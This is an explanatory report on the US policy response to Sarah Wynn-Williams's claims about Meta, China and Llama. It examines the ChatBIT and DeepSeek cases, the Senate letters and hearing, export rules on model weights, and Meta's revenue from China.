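# The US policy response to Sarah Wynn-Williams's claims about Meta, AI and China

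## The allegations, and what was known about Llama in China before April 2025

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), published a memoir of her years there in March 2025. In April she told a Senate subcommittee under oath that the company had courted the Chinese government, briefed it on artificial intelligence, and later helped Chinese AI through Llama, the family of language models that Meta lets people download. Senators of both parties pursued the claims, demanding documents and calling on Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to testify.

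Wynn-Williams's claims cover two periods, and she worked at the company during only the first. TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment* reports that she was at Facebook from 2011 to 2017. Facebook courted Beijing during those years, and in 2014 it began a plan to enter the Chinese market, which it called Project Aldrin internally. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, more than five years after she left, so her claims about what Llama did for Chinese AI depend on evidence that outsiders can check. A fair amount of that evidence was already public when she testified.

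### The book and the arbitration order

Flatiron Books, an imprint of Macmillan, published *Careless People* on 11 March 2025. Besides writing about China, Wynn-Williams alleges that Joel Kaplan, now Meta's policy chief, made inappropriate comments to her, and that the company fired her after she reported sexual harassment. Meta calls the book "false and defamatory", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Meta went to a private arbitrator instead of suing. It relied on the severance agreement Wynn-Williams signed in 2017, in which she promised not to disparage the company. On 12 March an emergency arbitrator, Nicolas Gowen, found that Meta would probably be able to show that she had breached the agreement. He barred her from promoting the book and, in wording quoted by The Bookseller, from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta.

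The ruling does not settle whether the book's claims about China or AI are true, although Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, presented it as confirmation that the book was false. The ban applies whether or not Wynn-Williams believes her comments to be true, as The Washington Times (2025) noted. More than a year later, in June 2026, Wynn-Williams (2026) asked a federal court in California to throw out the order. She argued in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the arbitrator had exceeded his authority and violated the First Amendment.

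### Open weights, and the leak of the first Llama

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's weights on servers it controls, and customers send in questions and get answers back. In an open-weight release, which senators and Meta usually call "open source", the developer puts the weights online. Anyone who downloads them can run the model unobserved on their own machines and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data.

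Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take the model back. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close an account or quickly fix a fault for every user. With downloaded weights there is no account to close, and every copy works as well as the original. Meta does attach a licence to Llama, but it can enforce the licence only if it learns of a breach, identifies who committed it and finds a court with jurisdiction over them. If a research institute of the Chinese military broke the licence, Meta would have little hope of finding such a court, and it might also struggle to detect the breach or identify the institute.

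Two senators raised much of this with Zuckerberg nearly two years before Wynn-Williams testified. Meta had intended the first Llama only for researchers it approved individually, but within days of its release someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg as chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). Their letter contained nine questions and requested answers by 15 June. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done to track the leaked copies, whether it had considered offering access through its own servers instead, and whether it had any rule for deciding that a model was too capable to release.

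In their letter, Blumenthal and Hawley granted that open models let outside researchers find flaws and can keep a few large firms from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta seemed to have made no serious assessment of the risks. As an example, they said ChatGPT refused a request to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while Llama wrote it. They also recognized that open models cannot be recalled once public, and wrote that these models "will always be available to bad actors".

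The senators were worried about misuse by spammers, fraudsters and cybercriminals, and their letter does not mention China. It is good evidence that Hawley and Blumenthal distrusted Meta's handling of Llama long before they had a whistleblower, but it gives no sign that they then thought Llama would help Beijing. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, and that experts feared the senators were threatening open-source AI as a whole. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, this time letting almost anyone who accepted the licence download it.

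### ChatBIT

Llama's link to the Chinese military became news on 1 November 2024, when Reuters published Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The reporters had found a Chinese paper from June of that year about a chatbot called ChatBIT. Two of the paper's six authors were from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 military dialogue records, to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions for operational decisions. They wrote that they would later explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command.

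ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the first Llama, though news reports differ on the version. Pomfret and Pang wrote "Llama 2 13B" but dated its release to February 2023, when the first Llama came out. Another printing of the Reuters text, in Pakistan Today, has "an earlier Llama 13B". *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the paper on ChatBIT, names the base model as "LLaMA-13B", with no 2. It also compares ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that other researchers had built on the first Llama. The fullest English account of the case is *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), by Sunny Cheung, an analyst of Chinese technology at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Cheung calls the base model Llama 2 but cites Meta's paper of February 2023 for it.

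The distinction matters because Meta tried to restrict the first Llama to approved researchers and then lost control of it. This was the model Hawley and Blumenthal had asked about. Zhang and colleagues do not explain in their abstract how they got it, but ChatBIT did not depend on Meta's later decision to let the general public download Llama. A law against such releases would have come too late to prevent ChatBIT.

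Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4, and that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance. The 90 percent figure has little to do with ChatBIT; Cheung traces it to a claim about Vicuna published in March 2023. Zhang and colleagues report that ChatBIT beat Vicuna on questions of military knowledge, by 2.4 points on BLEU and by between 1.6 and 3.2 points on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. They do not test whether the answer is true or useful to an intelligence officer. A model newly trained on 100,000 military dialogues might well score higher just because it had picked up the expected vocabulary.

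Cheung is more impressed and says ChatBIT is apparently "a powerful model". He describes a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna got wrong. One or two examples that the builders chose are weak evidence that the model is powerful. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and nobody has shown that the PLA put it into service. Zhang and colleagues collected their training records online, so the data was not a store of military secrets.

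Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, dismissed the 100,000 records as "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that most models train on. Her comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions are used in the first, general stage of training, which Meta had already paid for. Fine-tuning always uses far less data, which is why a free base model is worth having. Her doubt about what the researchers had achieved is still reasonable.

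Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta's terms prohibit use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but Cheung calls these restrictions "paper tigers". Pomfret and Pang pointed out that Meta has few ways to enforce them once a model is public, and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* added that enforcement is especially difficult when the model runs on servers abroad.

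ChatBIT was not the only case, and in the others the researchers did use Llama 2, which Meta had deliberately released to the public. A team at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence conglomerate, used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat. Cheung reports that their reward scores, the simulation's measure of success, rose by roughly 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at Norinco, an arms maker under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Other papers covered police work, including one on the city of Yueqing. This research shows that people who work for the Chinese military and police wanted to use Llama and were able to, but it doesn't show how much they gained compared with using a Chinese model.

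### Llama and DeepSeek

By the time Wynn-Williams testified, US policymakers worried less about ChatBIT than about DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI company owned by a Chinese hedge fund. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and came close to it in programming contests. Hawley introduced a bill that month to cut American AI off from China. If R1 had been developed from Llama, Meta had helped create American companies' strongest Chinese rival.

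Whether it did depends on what "based on Llama" means, and people use the phrase for three different things. A developer can start with Llama's weights and continue training them, as ChatBIT's developers did, which saves it the most expensive part of the work. It can also read Meta's papers and build a similar network, training its own weights from scratch. Or it can fine-tune a small Llama model on answers from its own stronger model, in which case the developer's model improves the Llama model rather than the reverse.

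*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rules out the possibility that DeepSeek started from Llama's weights when it trained V3, the December 2024 model on which R1 is based. The report states that "All learnable parameters are randomly initialized", meaning that training began from random numbers rather than an existing model's weights. DeepSeek then trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. This took 2.66 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost about $5.3 million at the rental price the report assumes. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3, so R1 has no Llama weights either.

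That is DeepSeek's own account, and the company had an interest in looking original. But V3's architecture supports it, and anyone can inspect that architecture because DeepSeek published the model's weights. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all of its layers have 256 specialised sub-networks, and each token goes to only eight of them, plus one that every token passes through. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model when V3 came out, is dense, meaning that it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Because of this difference, nobody can simply copy the weights of one model into the other.

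**Borrowing Llama's design.** V3 does not fit this description well either. V3 and Llama are both Transformers, but so is nearly every other language model. V3's two distinctive parts are its system of experts and a method of compressing what the model must keep in memory as it generates text, and DeepSeek had already tried both in its own V2. The V3 report presents Llama mainly as a competitor. DeepSeek's base model scores 61.6 against 49.0 for Llama 3.1 405B on a set of mathematics problems, but scores lower than Llama on some tests of reading comprehension.

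The papers on V3 and R1 do not establish how closely DeepSeek's first language models, from November 2023, followed Llama. A developer can copy a design from Meta's published papers without having the weights, so if those models did follow Llama closely, this kind of help would have reached China even if Meta had never released any weights.

**DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama on R1's answers.** *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning two Llama models and four Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, each on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. This technique, called distillation, trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. DeepSeek released the results under names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which could give the mistaken impression that R1 itself was built on Llama.

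The scores below are percentages for R1 and four of the six distilled models. AIME is an American mathematics contest for high-school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled into Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
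| Distilled into Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled into Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled into Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |

DeepSeek built R1 first and then used it to produce the distilled models, so R1 would still have scored 79.8 if Llama had never existed. DeepSeek did not need Llama for the small models either, since a Chinese base model did about as well, in one case at less than half the size. If anything, Meta benefited, because anyone in the United States could now download a version of Llama that reasoned much better than before.

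Llama may still have helped DeepSeek in looser ways. DeepSeek's engineers compared their models with Llama, and they may have learned things from running it that they never wrote down. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in V3's training data contained a significant number of answers written by the models of another American company, OpenAI, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They deny including such answers on purpose. OpenAI had not released the weights of those models.

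## April 2025: the document request, the hearing and Meta's reply

Senators had some of Wynn-Williams's internal documents before she testified. On 1 April, three weeks after her book came out, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg asking for records of Meta's dealings with China. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, signed the letter with Blumenthal, its senior Democrat, and Hawley, a member. Blumenthal and Hawley had questioned Zuckerberg about the leaked Llama model in 2023.

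### The letter of 1 April

The three senators gave Senate Resolution 94 of the 119th Congress as their authority. They described their subject as Meta's alleged work on censorship tools for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which it hoped would get it into the Chinese market. They set a deadline of 21 April. The letter was a document request and not a subpoena, so the law did not compel Meta to answer. It contained seven requests:

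1. All records of the company's preparations and operations in China since January 2014, including its contacts with officials such as Lu Wei, its Chinese partners and subsidiaries, a planned undersea cable to Hong Kong, and apps it launched in China.
2. All records about whether and how the Chinese military, DeepSeek or "any instrument of the CCP" had used Llama or Meta's other AI models.
3. Every message about Project Aldrin.
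4. The names and titles of everyone who worked on it.
5. All records exchanged with any national government since 2014 about censoring or removing content at its request.
6. All communications about whether and how to remove content for a government.
7. Every account and piece of content that Meta had removed or restricted at the request of Chinese officials, and the name of whoever gave final approval.

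Requests 5 and 6 cover every government in the world, so the senators can hardly have expected a full answer in 20 days. They asked Meta to send material as it became available.

In their letter, the senators summarised what CNN and The Washington Post had reported from the book: a three-year plan for China, censorship tools built with a Chinese partner, an offer of user data, and censorship of dissidents living abroad. They then made the letter's most important claim, that these accounts were "corroborated by internal records" the subcommittee had reviewed. This claim carries some weight because a Republican chairman and a Democratic ranking member made it together. But none of the accounts concerned AI, and although the senators asked for records about AI, they did not claim to have any.

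In request 2, the senators asked about Chinese use of models "developed by or in collaboration with Facebook/Meta". *Blumenthal, Johnson, & Hawley Open Investigation into Meta for Alleged Collaboration*, the press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, instead refers to the potential use of models "developed by or in collaboration with the CCP". Senator Ron Johnson's office used the same words in its version, *Sens. Johnson, Blumenthal, Hawley Open Investigation into Meta for Alleged Collaboration* (2025). The change may have been a drafting slip, but it alters the allegation. A Chinese laboratory can download and use Llama without Meta's help or knowledge, whereas developing a model "in collaboration" requires two willing parties.

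Both offices also wrote that Meta had allegedly worked to provide the party with AI tools, "including surveillance software". Blumenthal's staff added a subheading saying that whistleblower documents revealed a plan to build AI with the Chinese government. The senators wrote nothing like that in the letter. Perhaps the staff were counting Facebook's automated censorship tools as AI, which would be defensible, but a reader of the release would probably think of Llama and DeepSeek.

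The senators might have learned little even from a complete answer to request 2. Meta warned investors in its *Annual Report 2024* that it might have no insight into, or control over, what outsiders do with the AI models it releases, and that it could not guarantee that nobody would use them "to develop competing technologies". Meta would have its own emails about ChatBIT and DeepSeek, but probably no record of what the Chinese researchers did with the weights.

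### The hearing of 9 April

Eight days later Wynn-Williams testified as the only witness before a different panel, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which Hawley chairs. She did so despite the arbitration order, which she said prohibited her from speaking to members of Congress. Hawley said Meta was threatening her with $50,000 in damages "every time she mentions Facebook in public". Other senators described the threat more narrowly, as $50,000 for each disparaging remark.

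Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) shows that much of the hearing was not about AI. Hawley accused Zuckerberg of building censorship tools for Beijing, being willing to expose Americans' data, and lying to Congress. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat, recalled that Facebook had once refused to testify before him about human rights, saying it had no business operations in China. He called that "disingenuous at best" and spent most of his statement on harm to children and comparing technology companies with tobacco companies.

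Blumenthal said that Zuckerberg had "sold out America to China" and had personally approved the plans even though his engineers warned him of the risk. He also read out Zuckerberg's 2018 answer to the Senate that, because China had blocked Facebook since 2009, the company could not know exactly how the government would apply its content laws. Wynn-Williams replied that Facebook had by then been talking directly to the Chinese Communist Party for four years.

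Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the Republican chairman of the full Judiciary Committee, made the most serious allegation about AI. He said that, according to Wynn-Williams, Facebook had briefed both the Chinese Communist Party and the People's Liberation Army on AI software, knowing that this would advance the government's AI programme. Wynn-Williams had been in touch with his office and may have told his staff this. In her testimony, though, she never said that the army had been briefed, and she mentioned the Chinese military only in connection with Llama.

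Hawley displayed four internal documents:

- **Notes on Guo Wengui.** A Chinese official had asked Facebook to deal with the page of Guo, a dissident living in the United States. The notes listed Facebook's options, from doing nothing to doing more than the official expected. Facebook took Guo's profile down in April 2017 and made the ban permanent that September.
- **A chat about "phase zero".** Employees discussed identifying the traffic that China already blocked and having Facebook block it instead, as a test. One called it a "good way to build trust".
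- **An email about user data.** In exchange for being allowed to operate in China, Facebook would give the government access to the data of Chinese users, including those in Hong Kong.
- **A chat about advertising research.** Employees discussed research into the emotional state of young mothers. It had nothing to do with China.

The notes on Guo are damaging because Facebook's general counsel had told the Senate Intelligence Committee that there was no Chinese pressure to block the account. Meta maintains that it removed the page because Guo had published other people's personal information without their consent, as Roll Call's *Whistleblower* reported. Guo may have broken the rules while Beijing was pressing for his removal, but that would not make the general counsel's answer accurate.

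The email about user data supports less than Wynn-Williams had claimed. She wrote in her testimony that executives decided to give the party access to user data "including that of Americans", but the email mentions only Chinese users. She told Hawley that Facebook had considered putting servers in China to speed up the service, which would have mixed American data with Chinese data. When he asked whether Beijing could then have reached the American data, she answered "potentially, yes". She was now describing a risk that executives had accepted, rather than a decision to give the party access. Her claims about AI similarly weakened under questioning.

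None of the four documents concerned AI.

### What she offered for each AI claim

Wynn-Williams testified that Meta began briefing the party on emerging technologies, including AI, as early as 2015. She worked at the company then, so her own knowledge counts for more here than on her other AI claims. Hawley asked whether, to her knowledge, Facebook had briefed party members on AI, and she said yes. When he asked whether this had happened once or regularly, she replied, "I think this is a great area of investigation for your committee." She had given Grassley much the same answer when he asked what information and technology the company provided. When Blumenthal asked whether Facebook had shared AI models and facial recognition with Chinese security officials, she answered with a remark about Zuckerberg wrapping himself in the American flag.

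She was more forthcoming about the briefings in general. She said they ranged from meetings with Zuckerberg to sessions with ordinary engineers, and covered facial recognition, photo tagging, live video and data centre design. Facial recognition and photo tagging are AI and have obvious uses for a police state, but they are very different from a chatbot. She did not name an AI briefing she had attended, say who gave it, or identify anything the Chinese side learned that Facebook's engineers had not already published. Her claim that the briefings took place is quite believable, because a company trying to win over a government would naturally show off its technology, but their value to China is unknown.

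Wynn-Williams said she had documents about Facebook's pitch to the Chinese Communist Party. She told Hawley that Facebook had written down what it could offer the party under the heading "our value proposition", and had named American firms. As she paraphrased it for Grassley, the pitch was that China would no longer have to rely on companies like Cisco or IBM, because Facebook could supply the technical expertise. Her examples were more efficient data centres and help for engineers in understanding photo tagging. In her written testimony she also quoted an internal sales pitch about helping China "increase global influence and promote the China Dream".

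She offered to hand these papers over, and Grassley said he would appreciate it, but nobody showed them at the hearing. If they match her description, they are embarrassing for a company that now presents itself as America's champion against China. But they would still be a sales pitch, so they would show what Facebook was willing to promise, not what it delivered. Her written claim that the "explicit goal" was to help China outcompete American companies also goes further than her examples, because telling a customer that it can do without Cisco is ordinary salesmanship, even if this customer was unusual.

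**Llama and DeepSeek.** Wynn-Williams wrote that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek, a claim for which she relied on press reports. When Grassley asked whether Meta was currently giving the Chinese government access to AI, she said it had been "well reported" that Llama was part of what powers DeepSeek. She told Hawley it had been "widely reported" that DeepSeek's model was partly based on Llama. She had left Meta more than seven years earlier and did not claim inside knowledge. The reports she had in mind were probably wrong about R1 itself, which DeepSeek built on a model it had trained from scratch.

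In one question, Hawley said that Facebook was briefing Chinese officials "on this model", meaning Llama, and asked whether that sharing of information had helped lead to DeepSeek. Wynn-Williams had not said that anyone at Meta briefed China on Llama, and she did not say so in her answer, which relied on press reports. But she did not correct him either, and viewers could have thought that she had confirmed his claim.

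### Testing the "straight line"

Wynn-Williams wrote in her testimony that "there's a straight line you can draw" from the briefings to the news that China was developing military AI models with Llama. Roll Call took this news to be the Reuters report on ChatBIT.

The dates count against Wynn-Williams's claim. The briefings began in 2015, and an engineer explaining photo tagging to Chinese officials that year could not have told them about Llama or the type of network it uses, the Transformer. Google researchers published the Transformer in June 2017, and Wynn-Williams left Facebook later that year. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, and the paper on ChatBIT appeared in June 2024.

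A link is still possible in principle. The briefings may have taught Chinese engineers skills that they later used on language models, or contacts Facebook made in those years may have shaped its decision to release Llama. Wynn-Williams offered no evidence for either, and she would have been poorly placed to know about the second. Such a link would also explain little, because ChatBIT's developers needed Llama's weights, a set of military dialogues and some computing power, and they could have had all three even if Facebook had never sent anyone to Beijing.

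It is easier to defend the weaker claim that Meta twice put its own interests ahead of the risk that its technology would help the Chinese state, first by courting Beijing and then by releasing Llama. The documents on censorship and user data lend some support to this argument about the company's character. But Project Aldrin was aimed at the Chinese government, whereas China gained access to Llama along with the rest of the world. Whether releasing Llama was reckless is a question about open-weight models and doesn't depend on what Facebook told Chinese officials in 2015.

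In his letter to Zuckerberg the next day, Hawley listed the briefings and the military use of Meta's AI side by side, without repeating the "straight line" claim. But he wrote that the briefings had enabled Chinese officials "to compete effectively against American interests". Wynn-Williams had testified that this was a goal, but she had given no evidence that it was achieved.

### Meta's reply and the $18 billion

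Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". Its spokesman Ryan Daniels added that Zuckerberg had been open about his interest in China, that the press had reported the details more than a decade ago, and that "we do not operate our services in China today".

This is partly fair, because Facebook's ambitions in China were no secret, and Zuckerberg's trips to Beijing and his Mandarin lessons were famous. But the documents at the hearing concerned the terms of the plan, not its existence. The word "today" also means that the reply doesn't address 2014 to 2017. Meta neither admitted nor specifically denied the AI briefings in its statement, as quoted by Roll Call and CBS News' *Meta whistleblower tells senators Facebook worked "hand in glove" with Chinese government*.

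CBS News repeated Andy Stone's 2024 statement for Meta about Llama. Stone argued that the alleged role of "a single and outdated version" of an American model was irrelevant, because China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology and Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones, or faster. His point about Chinese alternatives is good, and DeepSeek's release of R1 had made it stronger by April 2025. But "irrelevant" is too strong, because Chinese military researchers chose Llama when they could have chosen something else, presumably for a reason.

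Wynn-Williams called Meta's statement about its services a lie. She testified that Meta had "a $18.3 billion business in China", its second-biggest market. Her figure is correct, as Meta's annual report lists $18.35 billion in revenue from China for 2024, about 11 percent of the company's total, up from $13.69 billion in 2023 and $7.40 billion in 2022. But the report also lists China, Iran and North Korea as places where governments restrict access to Facebook and some of Meta's other products.

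Both can be true because of how Meta assigns revenue to countries. The $18.35 billion is based on customers' addresses, and Meta's customers are mostly advertisers, not the people who use Facebook. If a clothing exporter in Guangzhou pays to show advertisements to shoppers in Ohio, Meta counts the money as Chinese revenue, even if nobody in China has opened Facebook. Meta says much of this revenue comes through a small number of resellers that serve advertisers based in China.

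Meta also publishes revenue by user location, and comparing the two sets of figures shows the effect. The regional totals below are for 2024, and those by user location are sums of quarterly figures.

| Region | By customer's address | By user's location |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | $63.2 billion | $72.1 billion |
| Europe | $38.4 billion | $38.8 billion |
| Asia-Pacific | $45.0 billion | $32.8 billion |
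| Rest of world | $17.9 billion | $20.8 billion |

Customers in Asia-Pacific paid Meta about $12 billion more than it earned from users there. In other regions customers paid less than Meta earned from users, with the largest gap in North America. Heavy spending by Chinese companies on ads aimed at people outside China would produce this pattern.

So the revenue figure does not show that Meta was lying about its services, or what its efforts to win over Beijing achieved. Project Aldrin was meant to bring Facebook to Chinese users but did not, and Meta's Chinese revenue more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, years after Wynn-Williams had left. She had other grounds for her accusation, including the Oculus virtual-reality business, which she said Facebook launched in China in 2014 with "a strategy of playing dumb". Meta wrote only that "several" of its products are not generally available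 in China, so others may be.

Meta warned investors that the Chinese government could reduce or eliminate the company's revenue from China, for instance in a trade dispute. With $18 billion a year at stake, Meta has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, whether or not people in China can use Facebook. Daniels's reply was accurate but incomplete, and it would have left most listeners thinking that Meta had little business with China.

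### The invitation to Zuckerberg and Grassley's letter

Hawley ended the hearing by calling on Zuckerberg to take the same oath and respond to the evidence, and Blumenthal joined the call. Afterwards Hawley said that Zuckerberg's past testimony on China had been highly misleading at best. NOTUS's *Josh Hawley Says Congress Might Refer Mark Zuckerberg to the Justice Department* quoted him as saying, "We may need to refer him to the Department of Justice."

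Hawley put the request in writing on 10 April. His letter, included in Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *‘We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth’* (2025), invited Zuckerberg to a second hearing under the same title, "A Time for Truth", with "Part II" added. Hawley listed six allegations as needing an answer, starting with the one about AI. The others concerned user data, Guo's removal, the general counsel's testimony about it, the censorship tool, and the damages Meta was seeking from Wynn-Williams. Hawley proposed no date but offered to find a suitable one with Meta. Zuckerberg was legally free to decline, as with the document request.

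Grassley (2025) told Zuckerberg in a letter of 14 April that Meta's pursuit of $50,000 for each disparaging statement was "clearly aimed at silencing" Wynn-Williams. He also raised her complaint that her severance agreement barred her from collecting a reward for reporting illegal conduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to its staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Congress created the rewards to encourage such reports, so an agreement that takes them away arguably discourages people from coming forward.

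Grassley asked Meta to answer three questions by 28 April: whether it had removed restrictive terms from its employment agreements; how many employees had asked since 2015 to disclose information to Congress or federal authorities, and whether Meta had let them; and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. He did not ask about his accusation, made five days before the letter, that Meta had briefed the Chinese army on AI. The investigations subcommittee's Request 2, due on 21 April, was still the only written demand for records about Llama and China.

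## Open models, export controls and competition with China after the hearing

When Wynn-Williams testified, the United States already had one rule on exporting AI models, and one bill would have gone much further. Both dated from January 2025, so neither was a response to her claims. But they show what legal limits could have been placed on Llama if senators had acted on her testimony.

### The diffusion rule

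In its last full week in office, the Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule mostly limited exports of advanced chips, but it also created a new control on model weights. An American company would need a licence to send certain weights to any other country, with exceptions for companies based in 18 close partner countries, such as Britain and Japan. The bureau would by default refuse licences to send those weights to China.

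The control applied only to closed models, whose developers had not published the weights, and only if training had taken at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The bureau left out open-weight models partly because it knew of none trained with that many operations and judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also thought that their benefits outweighed their risks for now, and gave small groups that study AI safety and small companies that make translation software as examples of who benefits.

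The bureau also exempted any closed model that was no more capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. If Meta had released a much stronger Llama, its American competitors could therefore have exported stronger closed models without a licence.

### Hawley's bill

Hawley introduced S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, on 29 January, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. His office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), described the bill as a response to DeepSeek and its aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity". The release did not mention Llama or open-weight models.

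The bill would ban exports of AI technology to China and imports of AI technology developed there, both starting 180 days after it became law. It would stop Americans from doing AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, and from intentionally sending research information directly to China. A year after enactment, Americans could no longer knowingly invest in or lend to Chinese AI companies that help the military, build surveillance tools or are implicated in human rights abuses.

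The definitions are very broad. "Artificial intelligence" includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which would seem to include spreadsheet programs. The trade bans cover any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities.

A company that broke the research ban would face a fine of up to $100 million and lose its federal contracts and licences, and an individual could be fined up to $1 million. The bill would also make the offence an aggravated felony under immigration law, so a Chinese scientist with a US green card could face deportation for working with a former colleague in Beijing. Violations of the import and export bans would carry the penalties in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which are up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

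The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no co-sponsors for the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* and no action after its introduction. At the April hearing, senators promoted bills on child safety, forced arbitration and payments to news publishers. Hawley did not bring up his own bill on American AI reaching China, even though a witness said that this had happened.

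### A worked example: posting Llama 3.1 405B

In July 2024 Meta made Llama 3.1 405B available to download worldwide. How would the rule, the bill and Meta's own licence have treated that release?

The diffusion rule estimates training operations as about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 percent of the threshold. Meta would therefore not have needed a licence even if it had kept the weights private and sent them to a single laboratory in Shanghai. The Llama model behind ChatBIT has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of the threshold.

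If Meta had trained a model three times as long, it would have crossed the rule's threshold, and Meta would have needed a licence to send the weights to the Shanghai laboratory. It would almost certainly not have got one. But it could still have posted the weights for everybody, including the laboratory, so the rule would have done nothing to keep Llama out of China. The rule would still have restricted where OpenAI or Google could store their strongest closed models, and it set security conditions against theft. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in arguing that exemptions for open weights made the rule largely symbolic.

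US export rules, as summarised in the forum post, treat technology as published if the public can get it "without restrictions on further dissemination". According to the post, Llama qualifies automatically. But Meta's licence attaches conditions to passing the model on, such as including a copy of the licence, and a lawyer could argue that these are restrictions. The bureau would have been unlikely to accept that argument, because it plainly meant to exempt open-weight models.

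Under S. 321 the answer is much less clear. Llama's weights easily meet the definition of AI technology, and the bill has no exemption for published models, but posting a file on an American website may not count as exporting it to China. The bill uses the 2018 act's definition of "export", which covers transmitting an item out of the country in any manner. On a strict reading, Meta exports Llama each time someone in China downloads it, and Meta knows that people there will. On a looser reading, the person downloading it is the exporter, or the definition doesn't cover published material, since existing export rules don't. The bill would give the Commerce Secretary 90 days to write regulations, which might settle the question either way.

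The research ban raises a similar problem. It applies to people who "intentionally" transfer research information "directly" to China. A public post is arguably neither an intentional nor a direct transfer to China, but a prosecutor might reply that Meta knew people there would read it.

This ambiguity matters because Meta could block Chinese internet addresses but could not stop someone in Singapore from passing a copy to China. If the strict reading won, the only safe course for an American company would be to stop releasing open weights. The import ban would also have made it illegal to bring R1 into the United States, along with the versions of Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers.

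Meta's licence would have allowed most Chinese users to download Llama 3.1. It requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, which would apply to Tencent but not DeepSeek. A civilian laboratory in Shanghai could have used the model lawfully, but a military institute would have broken Meta's ban on military use.

### Whether Meta gains from a strong Chinese rival

When Hawley asked Wynn-Williams why Facebook would want to help China with AI, neither of them mentioned the rule or the bill. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, she answered partly by pointing to the present, when nobody knows whether open or closed models will prevail. She said a company that has bet on open models could find "a strong threat from a Chinese model" helpful, because it could then call itself "the American open source option". Hawley added that Meta had the only other major open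 model in America, so it stood to reason that DeepSeek's success had made Llama more important.

Wynn-Williams described Meta's sales pitch accurately. On the day Hawley introduced his bill, Zuckerberg told investors that the world would settle on an open-source standard for AI and that the United States would benefit if that standard was American. Within days of DeepSeek's rise to prominence, Meta was using it as an argument for American open-source AI.

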